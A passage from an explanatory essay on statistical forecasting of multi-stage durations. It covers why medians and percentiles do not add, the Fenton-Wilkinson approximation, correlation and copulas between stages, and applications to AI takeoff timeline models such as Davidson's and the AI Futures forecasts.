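Ratios can also exaggerate the extremes. The largest overrun in the sample, 280 times the estimate, was a small software job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. But the sample leaves out cancelled projects, which probably included some of the worst. The data justify taking a power-law tail seriously for an IT-like stage, but not specifying α to one decimal place.

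### When to keep a mixture

A mixture is a weighted average of separate scenario curves. It can look heavy-tailed even if no scenario is, because a few very uncertain cases supply most of the extremes. Flyvbjerg and colleagues checked for this in the 2022 data by splitting the projects by size and type, and found similar tails in every group. *Double Whammy*, an earlier study of IT and communications projects, found instead that the overrun curve changed shape twice, from exponential to bell-shaped to power law, and argued that different causes operated in different ranges of overrun.

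A forecaster should keep the mixture if the slow cases have an identifiable cause, because a single distribution leaves out that information and can have a much longer tail. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an existing method works, in which case the stage takes a median of 1.5 years, and a 20% chance that it doesn't, in which case the median is 10 years. Each scenario is lognormal with a σ of 0.5. The mixture has a median of 1.8 years and a 90th percentile of 10. A single lognormal with the same median and 90th percentile has a 99th percentile of 41 years, compared with 23 for the mixture.

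The mixture is also easier to update. If the stage is still unfinished after 4 years, the chance that the method has failed rises from 20% to 91%, and the slow scenario gets almost all the weight in the forecast. A test of the method in the first few months could show sooner whether it works. If several stages depend on the same method, each simulated run should draw the scenario once and use it for all of them.

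Three overall quantiles cannot identify a mixture like this one, which has five parameters (a weight, two medians and two values of σ). The forecaster has to ask for the weight and separate quantiles in each scenario. If the scenarios overlap so much that the combined curve has one peak, and no one will learn which scenario holds, a single curve works nearly as well. Vazquez's model of construction delays is a simple and useful mixture, with some chance of no delay and a lognormal delay otherwise.

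### Running the chain under more than one family

Data rarely settle which family is right, so a forecaster can test whether the forecast depends on the choice. The forecaster runs it with the family that best fits the process, then with a lighter-tailed one and a heavier-tailed one, all matched to the same quantiles. The table shows the results for three independent stages, each with a median of 2 years and a 90th percentile of 6 years.

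| Family used for all three stages | Mean total | Median total | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 8.1 years | 7.4 years | 14 years | 21 years |
| Lognormal | 8.7 years | 7.4 years | 15 years | 27 years |
| Log-logistic | 9.4 years | 7.3 years | 16 years | 41 years |

A report can safely give the median as a single number. The 90th percentile varies by about two years across families, so "14 to 16 years" represents it better than "15". The 99th percentile nearly doubles, so the stated quantiles do not determine it, and a report should give the whole range and the families that produced it. If only one stage has a doubtful tail, changing the family for that stage alone shows how much of the range comes from that tail.

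Whether a change matters depends on the decision. Smart's *The Fractal Nature of Cost Risk* (2012) found that both the normal and the lognormal understate extreme cost growth, but also notes that budgets are not typically set at extreme percentiles. A lognormal is therefore fairly safe for setting a budget at the 70th percentile, but not for judging whether a programme could outlast its funding by decades. Estimating extreme percentiles also requires many simulated runs. Only ten of 1,000 totals lie above the 99th percentile, and with log-logistic stages, one extreme value among them can visibly shift the simulated mean.

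## Adding stage durations: why medians do not add

The medians of the three example stages add up to 6 years, but if the stages are independent, the chain has only about a 35% chance of finishing that soon. The table compares the sum of each statistic over the stages with the same statistic for the whole chain.

| Statistic | Sum over the three stages | Approximate value for the chain |
|---|---|---|
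| 10th percentile | 2 years | 3.6 years |
| Median | 6 years | 7.4 years |
| Mean | 8.7 years | 8.7 years |
| 90th percentile | 18 years | 15 years |

### Calculating the total by hand

The right-hand column comes from the Fenton-Wilkinson approximation, which replaces a sum of lognormals with a single lognormal that has the same mean and variance. Rook and Kerman (2015), in *Approximating the Sum of Correlated Lognormals*, trace it to R. I. Wilkinson's work at Bell Labs in the 1930s and a 1960 paper by Fenton. For the example chain it takes four steps:

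1. Find the mean and variance of each stage. The mean is 2.888 years. The variance of a lognormal is its squared mean times (e^(σ²) − 1), which is 9.05 here.
2. Add the means and add the variances. The chain's mean is 8.664 years. Variances add if the stages are independent, so the chain's variance is 27.16.
3. Find the lognormal with that mean and variance. Its σ² is ln(1 + variance/mean²), or ln(1 + 27.16/75.07), which is 0.309, so σ is 0.556. Its μ is ln 8.664 − 0.309/2, or 2.005.
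4. Read off the quantiles. The median is e^2.005, or 7.4 years. The 10th and 90th percentiles are e^(2.005 ± 1.2816 × 0.556), or 3.6 and 15.1 years.

The same curve gives the chance of meeting any deadline. For a deadline of 6, the logarithm is 1.792, which is 0.38 standard deviations below 2.005, and a normal variable falls below that point 35% of the time.

*Exponential Family Techniques for the Lognormal Left Tail* (2014) warns that the Fenton-Wilkinson method can be rather inaccurate when there are few terms or the terms are very uncertain, especially in the tails. The example chain has only three terms, but the errors are small. Numerical integration gives a 10th percentile of about 3.8 years, compared with the method's 3.6, and a 34% chance of finishing within 6 years, compared with 35%. The method is generally less accurate for early finishes. *On the Approximation of the Sum of Lognormals*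 (2015) rates it as acceptable in the upper tail and other methods as better in the lower tail. The tails differ because a very short total requires every stage to be short, while one long stage is enough to make the total long.

In Bernhardsson's model of software work, the ratio of actual to estimated time is lognormal with a median of 1. For three tasks that each have a median of 1 week and a σ of 1, he reports a median total of 3.98 weeks and a 99th percentile of 18.85 weeks. The Fenton-Wilkinson approximation gives nearly the same values, 3.94 and 18.87 weeks.

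The Fenton-Wilkinson approximation fails when one stage is far more uncertain than the others. Bernhardsson also adds three tasks with medians of 1 week and σ values of 0.5, 1 and 2, and reports a median total of 4.00 weeks. Fenton-Wilkinson gives 1.9 weeks, which is less than the 3 weeks obtained by adding the medians. The third task's very large variance makes the fitted lognormal far too wide, and for a fixed mean, a wider lognormal has a lower median. *Beyond Lognormal Sums* (2026) presents a more elaborate method that matches four moments of the sum instead of two, but a forecaster whose stages differ widely in uncertainty will usually find simulation easier.

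### A short simulation recipe

A Monte Carlo simulation of the chain draws a new standard normal number z for each stage in each run and calculates the stage's duration as 2 × e^(0.857z). In a spreadsheet, the formula is `=2*EXP(0.857*NORM.S.INV(RAND()))`.

With 10,000 runs, the simulated median will usually be within 0.1 years of the true median, the 90th percentile within 0.3 years and the 99th percentile within about a year. The average of the totals should be close to the exact mean of 8.7 years. If it isn't, there is probably a mistake in the setup.

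One easy mistake is to draw z once per run and use it for all three stages. That makes the stages perfectly correlated, and the simulation returns 2, 6 and 18 years, the same figures that adding the quantiles gives.

### Why the sum of medians is usually too early

The error arises because stage durations are skewed. A stage in the example can finish at most 2 years earlier than its 2-year median, but it has a 10% chance of exceeding the median by more than 4 years. One long overrun can cancel the time saved by several early finishes. Adding independent stages also makes the distribution of the total more symmetric, which moves its median towards its mean. In the example, the median of the total is just over halfway from the sum of the medians to the sum of the means.

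The error grows with the number of stages. The table applies Fenton-Wilkinson to chains of identical, independent example stages.

| Number of stages | Sum of medians | Median total | Chance of finishing within the sum of medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 50% |
| 2 | 4 years | 4.7 years | 41% |
| 3 | 6 years | 7.4 years | 35% |
| 5 | 10 years | 13.1 years | 27% |
| 10 | 20 years | 27.4 years | 16% |

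In a very long chain, the median total approaches 1.44 times the sum of the medians, because 1.44 is the ratio of each stage's mean to its median. The error is smaller when each stage is less uncertain. With three stages and a σ of 0.5, the median total is 8% above the sum of the medians, compared with 24% in the example.

When stage durations are left-skewed, adding their medians usually overestimates the median total. Suppose a stage has funding for four years and takes 1, 3 or 4 years with equal probability. Its median is 3 years. Two such stages in sequence have nine equally likely totals (2, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8 years). The median total is 5 years, but the medians add up to 6.

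Adding medians gives the correct median for the total when the stage durations are independent and symmetrically distributed, even if some are much more uncertain than others, because the total is then as likely to fall a given distance above the sum of the medians as below it.

### Adding the ends of intervals

The interval from 2 to 18 years contains about 94% of the example chain's probability, so it is much too wide for an 80% interval. Each stage has a 10% chance of exceeding its 90th percentile, but the chance that all three do so is one in 1,000. More often, a slow stage is partly offset by a faster one. For the same reason, the chain's standard deviation is 5.2 years (3.0 × √3), not the 9.0 years given by adding the three stages' standard deviations of 3.0 years each.

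Adding the stages' 10th percentiles or medians gives a date that is too early, while adding their 90th percentiles gives one that is too late. The error changes direction at about the 76th percentile, where the sum of the stage percentiles and the same percentile of the total duration are both about 11 years.

In *Fallacies and biases when adding effort estimates*, Jørgensen found this practice among software companies. He paid 44 companies in Europe and Asia to estimate projects and examined how they reached their totals. Six gave a minimum, a most likely and a maximum value for each part of the work. Four of the six added up the minimums, the most likely values and the maximums separately. The other two calculated means and added those.

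### Adding most likely values

The most likely duration of an example stage is about 11½ months, and three of these add up to 2.9 years. The three-stage chain has less than a 5% chance of finishing that quickly, and its most likely total duration is about 5½ years.

Cost estimators have known about this error for decades. Book (2004), in *How to Make Your Point Estimate Look Like a Cost-Risk Analysis*, credits the French engineers Giguet and Morlat with describing it in 1952, in an article on why public works cost more than their estimates. Book writes that well into the 1990s, American estimators added up the most likely cost of each element and often presented the total as the programme's most likely cost. The programme typically had only a 20% to 30% chance of costing that amount or less.

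Book proposes a shortcut for estimators who will not run a full analysis. They treat the sum as the 25th percentile of a triangular distribution and choose a ratio of worst-case to best-case cost. If the worst case is three times the best, the median is 17% above the sum and the 80th percentile is 44% above it. The shortcut suits moderately uncertain costs but fails on the example chain, where even a ratio of 10 raises the 2.9-year sum to a median of only 3.8 years, about half the correct figure.

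In GAO's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020), the most likely costs of the unmanned aircraft programme's seven elements add up to $2.47 billion. The mean of a triangular distribution is the average of its minimum, most likely and maximum values. Adding these means for the seven elements gives $2.63 billion, close to the simulated median of $2.61 billion. Software accounts for almost nine-tenths of the difference between $2.47 and $2.63 billion. It will most likely cost $35.5 million per aircraft and is unlikely to cost much less, but it could cost as much as $52.5 million. The distributions for the other six elements are close to symmetric, so adding their most likely costs introduces little error.

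According to GAO, a budget of $2.79 billion would have an 80% chance of being enough. Adding up the maximum costs would give $3.21 billion.

### How large the error is in software work

Jørgensen estimates the size of the error from two sets of records. In 42 software projects, actual effort averaged 1.42 times the estimated most likely effort. If the records represent future work, adding accurate most likely values would give a total 30% below the mean, and adding medians would give a total 21% below the mean. In 440 small programming tasks, the same ratio averaged 1.16. The most likely value and the median were about the same for these tasks, so adding either would give a total about 14% too low.

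These percentages depend on what the original estimates meant. Jørgensen treats them as most likely values but acknowledges that the developers may have meant different things by them. He also chose the two data sets because they were available.

He finds that the correct formula often would not have helped. The classic project-planning formula for the mean adds the minimum, four times the most likely value and the maximum, then divides by six. The typical company in his survey set its minimum and maximum 20% below and above the most likely value. With a symmetric range, the formula returns the most likely value, so adding the means gives the same total as adding the most likely values. If developers overlook the long right tail when they give their estimates, adding the means does not correct the omission.

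Bernhardsson found a similar pattern in a public set of software estimates. The median ratio of actual to estimated time was exactly 1, and the mean was 1.81. If the ratio does not depend on the size of the task, a long list of such tasks would take about 1.8 times the sum of its estimates, even though half the estimates were too high.

Bernhardsson then fitted a Student's t-distribution to the logarithms of the ratios and concluded that the mean ratio is infinite. That conclusion follows from his choice of distribution. The t-distribution has heavier tails than the normal, and any quantity whose logarithm follows a t-distribution has an infinite mean, whatever data went into the fit. A finite set of ratios cannot confirm that the mean is infinite. He calls the correctness of his model "a big if" and points out that he used only one data set.

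He concludes, more practically, that the most uncertain task matters most. In one example, seven tasks each have a median of 1 week. Six have a σ of 0.5 or 1, and one has a σ of 2. The mean total is 15.7 weeks, and the task with a σ of 2 contributes 7.4 of them, even though ranking the tasks by median would not distinguish it from the others.

### Subtracting one median date from another

Forecasts often give dates for two milestones, and readers subtract one from the other to find the gap. As with addition, this gives the mean gap if the dates are means, but it generally does not give the median gap if they are medians.

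Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His model simulates investment, improvements in chips and algorithms, and the contribution of AI to its own development. Epoch AI, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes a companion website that summarises 10,000 runs with randomly drawn inputs. The published results include these figures for the economy as a whole:

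| Statistic | Year of 20% automation | Year of 100% automation | Difference between the two years | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2027.7 | 2029.6 | 1.9 years | 0.8 years |
| Median | 2038.3 | 2043.3 | 5.0 years | 2.9 years |
| 80th percentile | 2058.8 | 2070.3 | 11.5 years | 7.6 years |
| Mean | 2046.5 | 2051.5 | 5.0 years | 5.1 years |

The median date for full automation is 5.0 years after the median date for 20% automation, but the median gap between the two milestones is 2.9 years. Adding the median gap to the median date for 20% automation therefore gives 2041.2, about two years before the median date for full automation.

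The discrepancy arises because the runs rank differently in each column. The run with the median date for 20% automation is usually not the run with the median date for 100%, and neither may have the median gap. Suppose there are only three runs, in which the milestones arrive in 2030 and 2031, 2036 and 2048, and 2042 and 2044. The median dates are 2036 and 2044, which are 8 years apart, but the gaps are 1, 12 and 2 years, so the median gap is 2 years. The mean dates are 2036 and 2041, and their difference of 5 years equals the mean gap.

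Davidson's single run with his best guess for every input also takes about 5 years to get from 20% to 100%, but this matches the difference in median dates only by coincidence. He attributes the simulation's shorter median to differences in the inputs. For example, the random draws exclude combinations that imply AI could already have automated more than a small share of work, which reduces the typical amount of progress needed between the milestones.

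The published gaps cover only the 89% of runs in which full automation arrived before 2100, while the median dates cover all runs. The excluded runs probably have longer gaps, because Davidson found that AI that is harder to develop also tends to take longer to get from 20% to 100%. But the cut-off cannot explain most of the discrepancy. Even if every excluded run had a gap longer than 2.9 years, the median over all runs would be roughly the 56th percentile of the published gaps, which is about 3.5 years and still well short of 5.0.

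The cut-off also affects the means. Subtracting one from the other gives the exact mean gap only if both cover the same runs and use the actual dates. A run that passes 2100 has no recorded date for full automation, so the average cannot include its true date. The means of 5.0 and 5.1 years are therefore close partly by luck, and the true mean gap over all runs is probably longer.

To forecast the gap between two milestones, a modeller should record it in every run and take the median of those gaps. The median gap cannot be recovered from the quantiles of the two dates alone, because they do not show which dates came from the same run. Combining figures from two versions of a model causes further trouble. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model's technical documentation, gives a median of 2045 for full automation, but its median of 3.6 years for the gap comes from a different set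 of runs.

Davidson's dates are now outdated. A 2025 update to the model's inputs, with faster growth in computing power and more automation already under way, moved its central date for full automation from about 2040 to about 2030. Newer forecasts use different models and milestones. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) covers only AI research and development. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Subtracting 2028 from 2032 does not forecast the time between these two milestones, because the dates are medians and come from different models.

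## Correlation between stages

The three-stage chain has a median of 7.4 years if the stage lengths are independent, but in practice they rarely are. A forecaster who learned that the first stage had taken 6 years instead of 2 would usually expect the second to be slow as well. Allowing for this correlation lowers the chain's median, raises its 90th percentile, and leaves its mean at 8.7 years.

The variance of a total is the sum of the stages' variances plus a term for every pair of stages:

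Var(total) = Σ sᵢ² + 2 Σ rᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

Here sᵢ is the standard deviation of stage i's duration, rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the durations of stages i and j, and the second sum counts each pair once. If all n stages have the same standard deviation s and every pair has the same correlation r, the variance of the total duration is ns²(1 + (n − 1)r). For ten stages with a correlation of 0.2, the factor 1 + (n − 1)r is 2.8, so the standard deviation is √2.8, or 1.67, times what it would be if the stages were independent. A forecaster who assumes independence therefore understates it by 40%.

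A weak correlation has this much effect because ten stages form 45 pairs. With 100 stages and the same correlation of 0.2, the understatement is 78%. In *Statistical dependence in risk analysis for project networks using Monte Carlo methods*, van Dorp and Duffey (1999) call the assumption of independence a serious flaw in most simulations of project schedules.

### The effect on the three-stage chain

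When stage durations are lognormal, the correlation between their logarithms (ρ) is easier to work with. The table shows the example chain at three values of ρ.

| Correlation between log durations (ρ) | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 years | 7.4 years | 15 years | 27 years |
| 0.5 | 2.7 years | 6.7 years | 17 years | 35 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 6 years | 18 years | 44 years |

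The middle row comes from the same Fenton-Wilkinson steps, except that the chain's variance now includes the correlation between stages. For two stages with the same σ, the correlation between the durations themselves is (e^(ρσ²) − 1)/(e^(σ²) − 1), which is 0.41 when ρ is 0.5. The chain's variance is therefore 27.16 × (1 + 2 × 0.41), or about 49.4.

In the bottom row, all the stages land on the same percentile within each run, so each quantile of the total is the sum of the stages' quantiles. This holds for every quantile only when the stages are perfectly correlated. A forecaster who adds three medians to get 6 years has in effect assumed perfect correlation. If the stages are only partly correlated, that median is too early, while a simulation with independent stages gives a median that is too late and a tail that is too thin.

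The median moves because the distribution is skewed. Correlation produces more runs in which every stage is short and more in which every stage is long. The mean stays at 8.7 years, so the typical run has to be shorter to offset the few very long ones. With symmetric durations, the median would not move. GAO's guidance on schedules includes a mild example from a simulated house-building project. Adding a correlation of 0.9 between related trades moved the median finish by one day, from 25 to 24 February, but the 80th percentile from 4 to 9 March.

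### Why stages run long together

Stages often depend on the same inputs, such as funding or computing power, and a shortage of one slows every stage that needs it. In GAO's example, if a technology is less mature than the planners assumed, design, fabrication and testing will all take longer.

One hidden difficulty can also affect several stages. Suppose an AI system is unreliable on long tasks for a reason nobody understands. The developers may reach the first milestone with a workaround, then face a harder form of the same problem on the way to the second.

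The third cause is the forecaster's own bias. Someone who habitually underestimates will underestimate every stage, so the errors are correlated even if the stages have nothing in common. In *PERT 21*, Trietsch and Baker (2011) represent shared influences with a single random factor that multiplies every duration in a project. The factor can stand for a productive team, a bad year or an optimistic planner. In the example chain, a ρ of 0.5 corresponds to a shared factor with a median of 1 and a 10% chance of exceeding 2.2.

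A shared factor matters most in long chains, because the errors it causes don't average out as independent errors do. The total for 100 of the example stages would have a standard deviation of only about 10% of the mean if the stages were independent, but 67% with a ρ of 0.5.

Trietsch and Baker tested whether activity times were independent in two families of real projects by comparing each project's total activity time with the distribution that independence implied. In the family of five, one total fell above the 99th percentile and two fell below the 1st. If activity times were independent, three such extremes in five projects would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. In the family of nine, eight projects would have missed a deadline that they were supposed to have a 90% chance of meeting. This is weaker evidence of correlation, because Trietsch and Baker attribute most of the result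 to estimates that were consistently too low. Fourteen projects is a small sample, but Trietsch and colleagues also concluded from field data that project activities are dependent and that a shared factor can represent the dependence.

Stages can also be negatively correlated. A team that spends a long time on the first stage may build tools and skills that shorten the second. Uncertainty about where the first stage ends also creates negative correlation, because a later boundary lengthens the first stage and leaves less work for the second. GAO considers negative correlation less common than positive correlation in project management.

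Three stages can't all move in opposite directions, which limits how negative their correlations can be. For the logarithms of three similar stages, the variance formula contains the factor 1 + 2ρ. Variance cannot be negative, so a correlation shared by all three pairs cannot be below −0.5. At that limit, the example chain has a median of about 7.6 years and a 90th percentile of about 12. Negative correlation therefore narrows the forecast considerably but hardly changes its median.

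### Asking a forecaster for the correlation

Few people can say whether their ρ is 0.3 or 0.6. It is easier to answer a question about years, such as "If stage one took 6 years, what is your median for stage two?" In the example, 6 years is three times the median of stage one, or ln 3 above it on the log scale. If the logarithms are jointly normal, the centre of stage two's distribution moves up by ρ ln 3 on that scale, so the answer should be 2 × 3^ρ years.

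| Median for stage two if stage one took 6 years | Implied ρ |
|---|---|
| 1.5 years | −0.26 |
| 2 years | 0 |
| 2.5 years | 0.20 |
| 3 years | 0.37 |
| 3.5 years | 0.51 |
| 4 years | 0.63 |
| 6 years | 1 |

For stages with different medians and spreads, the expected answer is m₂ × (x/m₁)^(ρσ₂/σ₁), where x is the supposed length of stage one, m₁ and m₂ are the medians, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the logarithms. The forecaster should answer as if they had just watched stage one take 6 years and learned whatever that would teach them about their own optimism. Otherwise the answer accounts for shared inputs and hidden difficulties but not for forecaster bias.

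Further questions can test the first answer. With a ρ of 0.5, the median for stage two should be about 14 months if stage one took 8 months. A forecaster who says 3.5 years after a slow first stage but 2 years after a fast one expects a delay in stage one to lengthen stage two but doesn't expect a fast stage one to shorten it, and no single ρ can represent that. If the first two stages each took 6 years, the median for the third should be about 4.2 years. The 80% interval for stage two after a 6-year first stage should run from about 1.3 to 9 years, so even a fairly strong correlation leaves a lot of uncertainty.

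Cost estimators have another method, described in training slides from the International Cost Estimating and Analysis Association (ICEAA, 2017). The analyst lists the risk factors that two activities share and calculates a correlation from them. For example, two tasks that both need an extra welder have a correlation of 0.40.

Setting correlations pair by pair gets harder as the number of stages grows. Harris, McRitchie and Smart (2023), in *One Number to Correlate Them All*, point out that 100 cost elements have 4,950 pairs, and that some combinations of values contradict each other. If stage one has a correlation of 0.9 with both stage two and stage three, the correlation between stages two and three must be at least 0.62. Some software adjusts inconsistent values to make them fit together, without telling the user.

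GAO recommends simulating the risks instead of specifying correlation coefficients. The analyst lists events such as a late supplier, gives each a probability and an effect, and assigns each event to every stage it would delay. When an event occurs in a simulated run, it delays all of those stages, which makes their durations correlated. This works well for causes the analyst can name, but a shared bias or an unsuspected difficulty still needs a separate factor.

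### Simulating correlated stages with a copula

A copula is a rule that links the percentiles on which several quantities land, without changing the distribution of any one of them. The most common is the Gaussian copula. For a correlation of zero or more that is the same for all pairs, each run of the simulation takes three steps:

1. Draw one standard normal number z₀ for the whole run and another, zᵢ, for each stage.
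2. Combine them for each stage as √ρ × z₀ + √(1 − ρ) × zᵢ.
3. Convert each result to a percentile and look up the duration at that percentile on the stage's own CDF.

For the lognormal example, the last step uses the same formula as before. With a ρ of 0.5 and each run's shared draw in column A, it becomes `=2*EXP(0.857*(SQRT(0.5)*$A1+SQRT(0.5)*NORM.S.INV(RAND())))`. Because the copula only handles percentiles, one stage can be lognormal, another log-logistic and a third a curve drawn through nine quantiles.

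The Gaussian copula's weakness is that the link between stages fades in the tails. If ρ is 0.5 and stage one runs past its 90th percentile, stage two has a 32% chance of running past its own 90th percentile, compared with 10% if the stages were independent. The corresponding chance is 13% at the 99th percentile and 5% at the 99.9th. For any ρ below 1 it goes to zero in the limit, so the most extreme delays are nearly unrelated in the model.

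Disasters often affect every part of a programme at once. Smart (2014), in *Robust Default Correlation for Cost Risk Analysis*, gives the example of a budget cut and notes that ordinary correlated normal and lognormal models do not reproduce this pattern.

A Student's t copula keeps some of the link between stages even at the extremes. It divides all the normal numbers in a simulation run by one shared random quantity, so a run that is extreme for one stage tends to be extreme for the others. With four degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, when stage one is extremely slow, stage two has at least about a 25% chance of being extremely slow too, however high the cutoff for "extremely slow" is set. The t copula also links extremely fast stages to each other, which is realistic for few chains of milestones.

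Harris and colleagues describe a cruder method in SEER, a commercial suite of cost-estimating tools. At a setting of 60%, SEER uses the same percentile for every element in 60% of the runs and independent percentiles in the rest. This keeps the elements' extreme values strongly linked, but it assumes that in most projects every element falls at the same percentile.

The choice of copula has little effect on the example chain's median but a large effect on the chance that it takes 40 years. Forecasters rarely have data on joint extremes, so the t copula's extra parameter is usually a guess. A mixture of scenarios is better for modeling one particular disaster, such as the failure of a method that every stage relies on.

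### Default correlations and the evidence for them

Analysts who have no estimate of the correlation often use a default value. Book recommended 0.2 in 1999, based on a chart of the error from ignoring correlation at each level of true correlation. The error rises steeply up to a correlation of about 0.2 and then flattens, so assuming 0.2 instead of 0 removes most of the potential error. The curve follows from the formula and doesn't show how strongly real costs move together.

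US government practice later settled on a correlation of 0.3. According to slides from ICEAA (2013), the guidance in a joint handbook issued that year was to measure correlations first and use 0.3 only as a fallback. The US Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center (AFNWC, 2025) still recommends 0.3 when no better information is available.

Smart argues for a default correlation of 0.63. He assumes that the true correlation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and looks for the default that minimises the average percentage error in the total's standard deviation. For a very large number of elements, dividing the error by the true standard deviation gives a default of 0.25, dividing by the assumed one gives 0.63, and not dividing at all gives 0.5. Smart prefers to divide by the assumed value because an analyst never knows the true one, but this makes any error look smaller when the assumed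 value is larger, which favours a high default. All three defaults also depend on his assumption about the true correlation.

Smart acknowledges that the cost data suggest a lower correlation than his figure. Average correlations in two models of spacecraft costs were between 16% and 21%, and an earlier study of spacecraft found 20% to 40%. He calls this evidence scant because it covers one type of hardware, and adds that cost estimators are not known for overestimating. SEER's hardware and software tools use a default of 0.6, close to Smart's figure, while Harris and colleagues report that the suite's other products assume independence by default.

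Durations may be more strongly correlated than costs. Huang, Pedigo and colleagues (2015), in *Data-Driven Guidelines for Correlation of Cost and Schedule Growth*, compared early and late schedule estimates for NASA missions.

| What grew | Pair compared | Correlation | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Spacecraft and instrument | 0.68 | 13 |
| Schedule | Two instruments on one mission | 0.61 | 25 |
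| Cost | Management and flight system | 0.12 | 26 |
| Cost | Management and payloads | 0.39 | 26 |
| Cost | Flight system and payloads | 0.30 | 29 |

Huang and colleagues suggest a default of about 0.6 for schedules. Thirteen missions cannot support much precision, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. The 25 instrument pairs come from only nine missions, so they are not independent observations either. More importantly, a spacecraft and its instruments are built at the same time for the same launch, and a delay to the launch date can stretch both schedules. Stages that follow one another over many years share fewer such pressures. The NASA figures are therefore good evidence that correlations between durations can be large, and poor evidence for 0.6 in a chain of research milestones. (Kokotajlo and Lifland used a correlation of 0.8 in their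 takeoff forecast.)

For a short chain, the choice of default correlation matters much less than whether the forecaster uses one at all. These defaults apply to durations, not to their logarithms. In the example chain, a correlation of 0.2 between durations gives a median of 7.1 years and a 90th percentile of 16 years, while a correlation of 0.6 gives 6.5 and 17 years. The choice matters more in a cost estimate with 100 elements, where assuming 0.2 when the true correlation is 0.6 understates the standard deviation by about 40%, compared with 20% in the three-stage chain. A forecaster with only a few stages can ask the question about a 6-year first stage instead of using a default.

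### Early coders and fast takeoffs

In the model that AI Futures published in December 2025, the date when AI automates coding is correlated with how quickly superintelligence follows. Forecasts of advanced AI often treat these two questions separately.

The speed of takeoff in that model depends partly on how long each successive doubling of the AI research speedup takes. AI 2027, the April 2025 scenario to which Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast belongs, had each doubling take about 70% as long as the one before. In the newer model, doublings shorten at least that sharply in 17% of all runs. Among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, the share is 35%. By Bayes' rule, a run with such sharply shortening doublings is about 2.6 times as likely to reach the coder in 2027 as a run without them. (These shares isolate improvements in research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting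 experiments, so they are not the chance that the whole takeoff is as fast as in AI 2027.)

AI Futures gives two reasons for the link. First, some of the model's parameters make automation more powerful both before and after the superhuman coder, so a high value makes the coder arrive sooner and also speeds up what follows. Second, the modellers specified a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at research taste. That correlation is a judgement they put into the model, so the 35% is not independent evidence for it.

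Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, doubts that the link has the right sign. He argues that if the coder arrives late, a vast amount of computing power will have accumulated by then. The first methods to cross the threshold will probably also use that power inefficiently, leaving plenty of room for quick improvement. Takeoff could then be extremely fast in the runs where the model tends to make it slow. Both arguments could be true, since one concerns how easy AI research is and the other how much hardware exists when the coder arrives. The sign depends on which effect is stronger, and there are no data from a takeoff to settle that.

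The link also matters when a forecaster wants to adjust only one of the two answers. In the AI Futures Project's update for the second quarter of 2026, Brendan Halstead thought the model was overconfident about the arrival of the automated coder. He lowered the probability of arrival by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He also adjusted the length of the takeoff that follows, which is the period until AI matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In each run, he either capped it at two, five or ten years or left it uncapped, chosen at random, and with 25% probability he set a minimum of six months.

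To combine the changes, Halstead reweighted whole runs. If he had used only the two dates above, a run with a coder before 2030 would have 60/70, or 0.86, of its original weight. A run with a coder between 2030 and 2035 would keep its weight, and a later run would have about double. Each run keeps its own takeoff, so early coders stay paired with the takeoffs simulated in the same runs.

Drawing a new coder date and a takeoff length separately would break those pairs. Suppose half of a model's runs reach the coder in 2028 and finish takeoff one year later, and the other half reach it in 2034 and finish takeoff five years later. A forecaster who gives the late runs 75% of the weight gets a 25% chance that takeoff ends in 2029 and a 75% chance that it ends in 2039. If the forecaster instead draws the date from the new weights and the length from the original runs, half the simulated takeoffs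 end in 2033 or 2035, although no run of the model ends in either year.

Reweighting preserves the model's link even if that link is wrong, so it does not resolve Kokotajlo's doubt. It also works badly if the forecaster gives a lot of weight to dates that few runs produce, because those few runs then determine the result.

### Adding a gap to an uncertain start date

Someone who is unsure when the superhuman coder will arrive might draw its date from a distribution, draw a gap from Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast, which assumes March 2027, and add the two. That is correct only if the gap has the same distribution for every start date. The general formula is

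P(finished by t) = Σ P(start at d) × P(gap ≤ t − d, given a start at d)

with the sum running over the possible start dates. The shortcut replaces the last term with the gap distribution for March 2027, whatever the value of d. In the AI Futures Model, that would apply the takeoffs typical of 2027 coders to coders that arrive in 2035.

The first two stages of the running example show how large the error can be. If ρ is 0.5 and the forecaster estimates stage two only for a world in which stage one took 8 months, the median for stage two is 14 months. If the forecaster then adds that same distribution to every possible length of stage one, the two-stage total has a median of 3.5 years and a 90th percentile of about 8 years. The correct figures are 4.3 and 11 years.

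The forecaster can avoid the error by asking for the gap between the two milestones at an early, a middle and a late start date, then interpolating between the answers. A simulation that generates both milestones in the same run does this automatically.

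## Stages that speed up later stages: AI takeoff models

In an AI takeoff, the period of rapid improvement after AI takes over much of AI research, each milestone is an AI system that then does part of the research for the next stage. In most other chains, a forecaster can learn something about the next stage when one is finished, but finishing it doesn't change how fast people work on the next. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland says that more capable AI builds its successor sooner, but that diminishing returns in software research work against this speedup.

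A forecaster therefore has to convert the amount of research in each stage into calendar time before adding the stages together. Kokotajlo and Lifland's April 2025 takeoff forecast gives both the amounts and the speeds of research.

### Four milestones and three amounts of work

The forecast runs through four kinds of AI system:

- A superhuman coder does the coding work of an AI company's best coder, but faster and more cheaply.
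- A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including choosing the experiments, 30 times as fast and in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far ahead of the company's best researcher as that person is ahead of the median one, measured in ratios. If the best researcher is 3 times as good as the median, this system is 9 times as good as the best.
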